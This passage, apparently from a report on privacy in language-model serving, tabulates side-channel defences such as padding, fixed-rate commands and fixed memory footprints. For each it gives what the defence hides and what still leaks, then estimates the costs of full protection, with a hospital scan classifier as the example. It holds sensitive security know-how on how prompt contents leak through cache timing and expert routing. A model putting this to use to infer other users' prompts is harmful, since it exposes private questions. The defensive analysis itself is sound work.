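| Minimum delay for cached prompts | Whether another customer sent the same text | Remote customers | Answer length; hardware signals |
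| Fixed-rate commands, as in Telekine | The timing of individual kernels | The operator | Total running time, unless the customer disguises it |
| Constant memory footprint | How much host memory the model writes to | A co-tenant on another GPU | How fast and how long it writes |
| Padding the experts' workloads | Which experts a prompt used | Anyone who can count or time their work | Prompt and answer length |
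| Token table with a fixed access pattern | The words of a prompt | The operator | The prompt's length |

Cryptography offers a strong argument for full protection, because attackers eventually exploited every relaxation of its rules. But an encryption key may stay the same for years, and an attacker can measure its use thousands of times. A user usually sends a private question only once, so a defence that leaves a faint signal may protect the question well even if it would not protect a key. The instructions a company adds to every prompt are more like a key, since an attacker can measure their effect on many requests.

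Padding a 100-token answer to 1,024 tokens takes about 10 times the work, and hiding the experts completely could multiply that by 2.71, for a total of about 28 times. Rounding the answer up to 256 tokens and using the lighter expert padding would reduce the total to about 3.5 times. These are rough estimates that assume expert computation accounts for most of the work and that the DNA model's overhead applies to a chatbot. Full protection would also require padding every prompt and giving up speculative decoding and cache reuse.

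Few chatbot providers would accept a 28-fold increase, but full protection could be practical for narrower tasks. A hospital that uses a model to sort scans into ten categories could give every scan the same dimensions, use a network without experts or early exits, and return one label of fixed size. The main remaining sources of timing variation would be skipped zeros and changes in clock speed. A hospital chatbot that discusses the same scans would be much harder to protect, so a provider could start with the secret whose exposure would harm patients most, such as the words of the prompt, and leave the exact length of the answer exposed.
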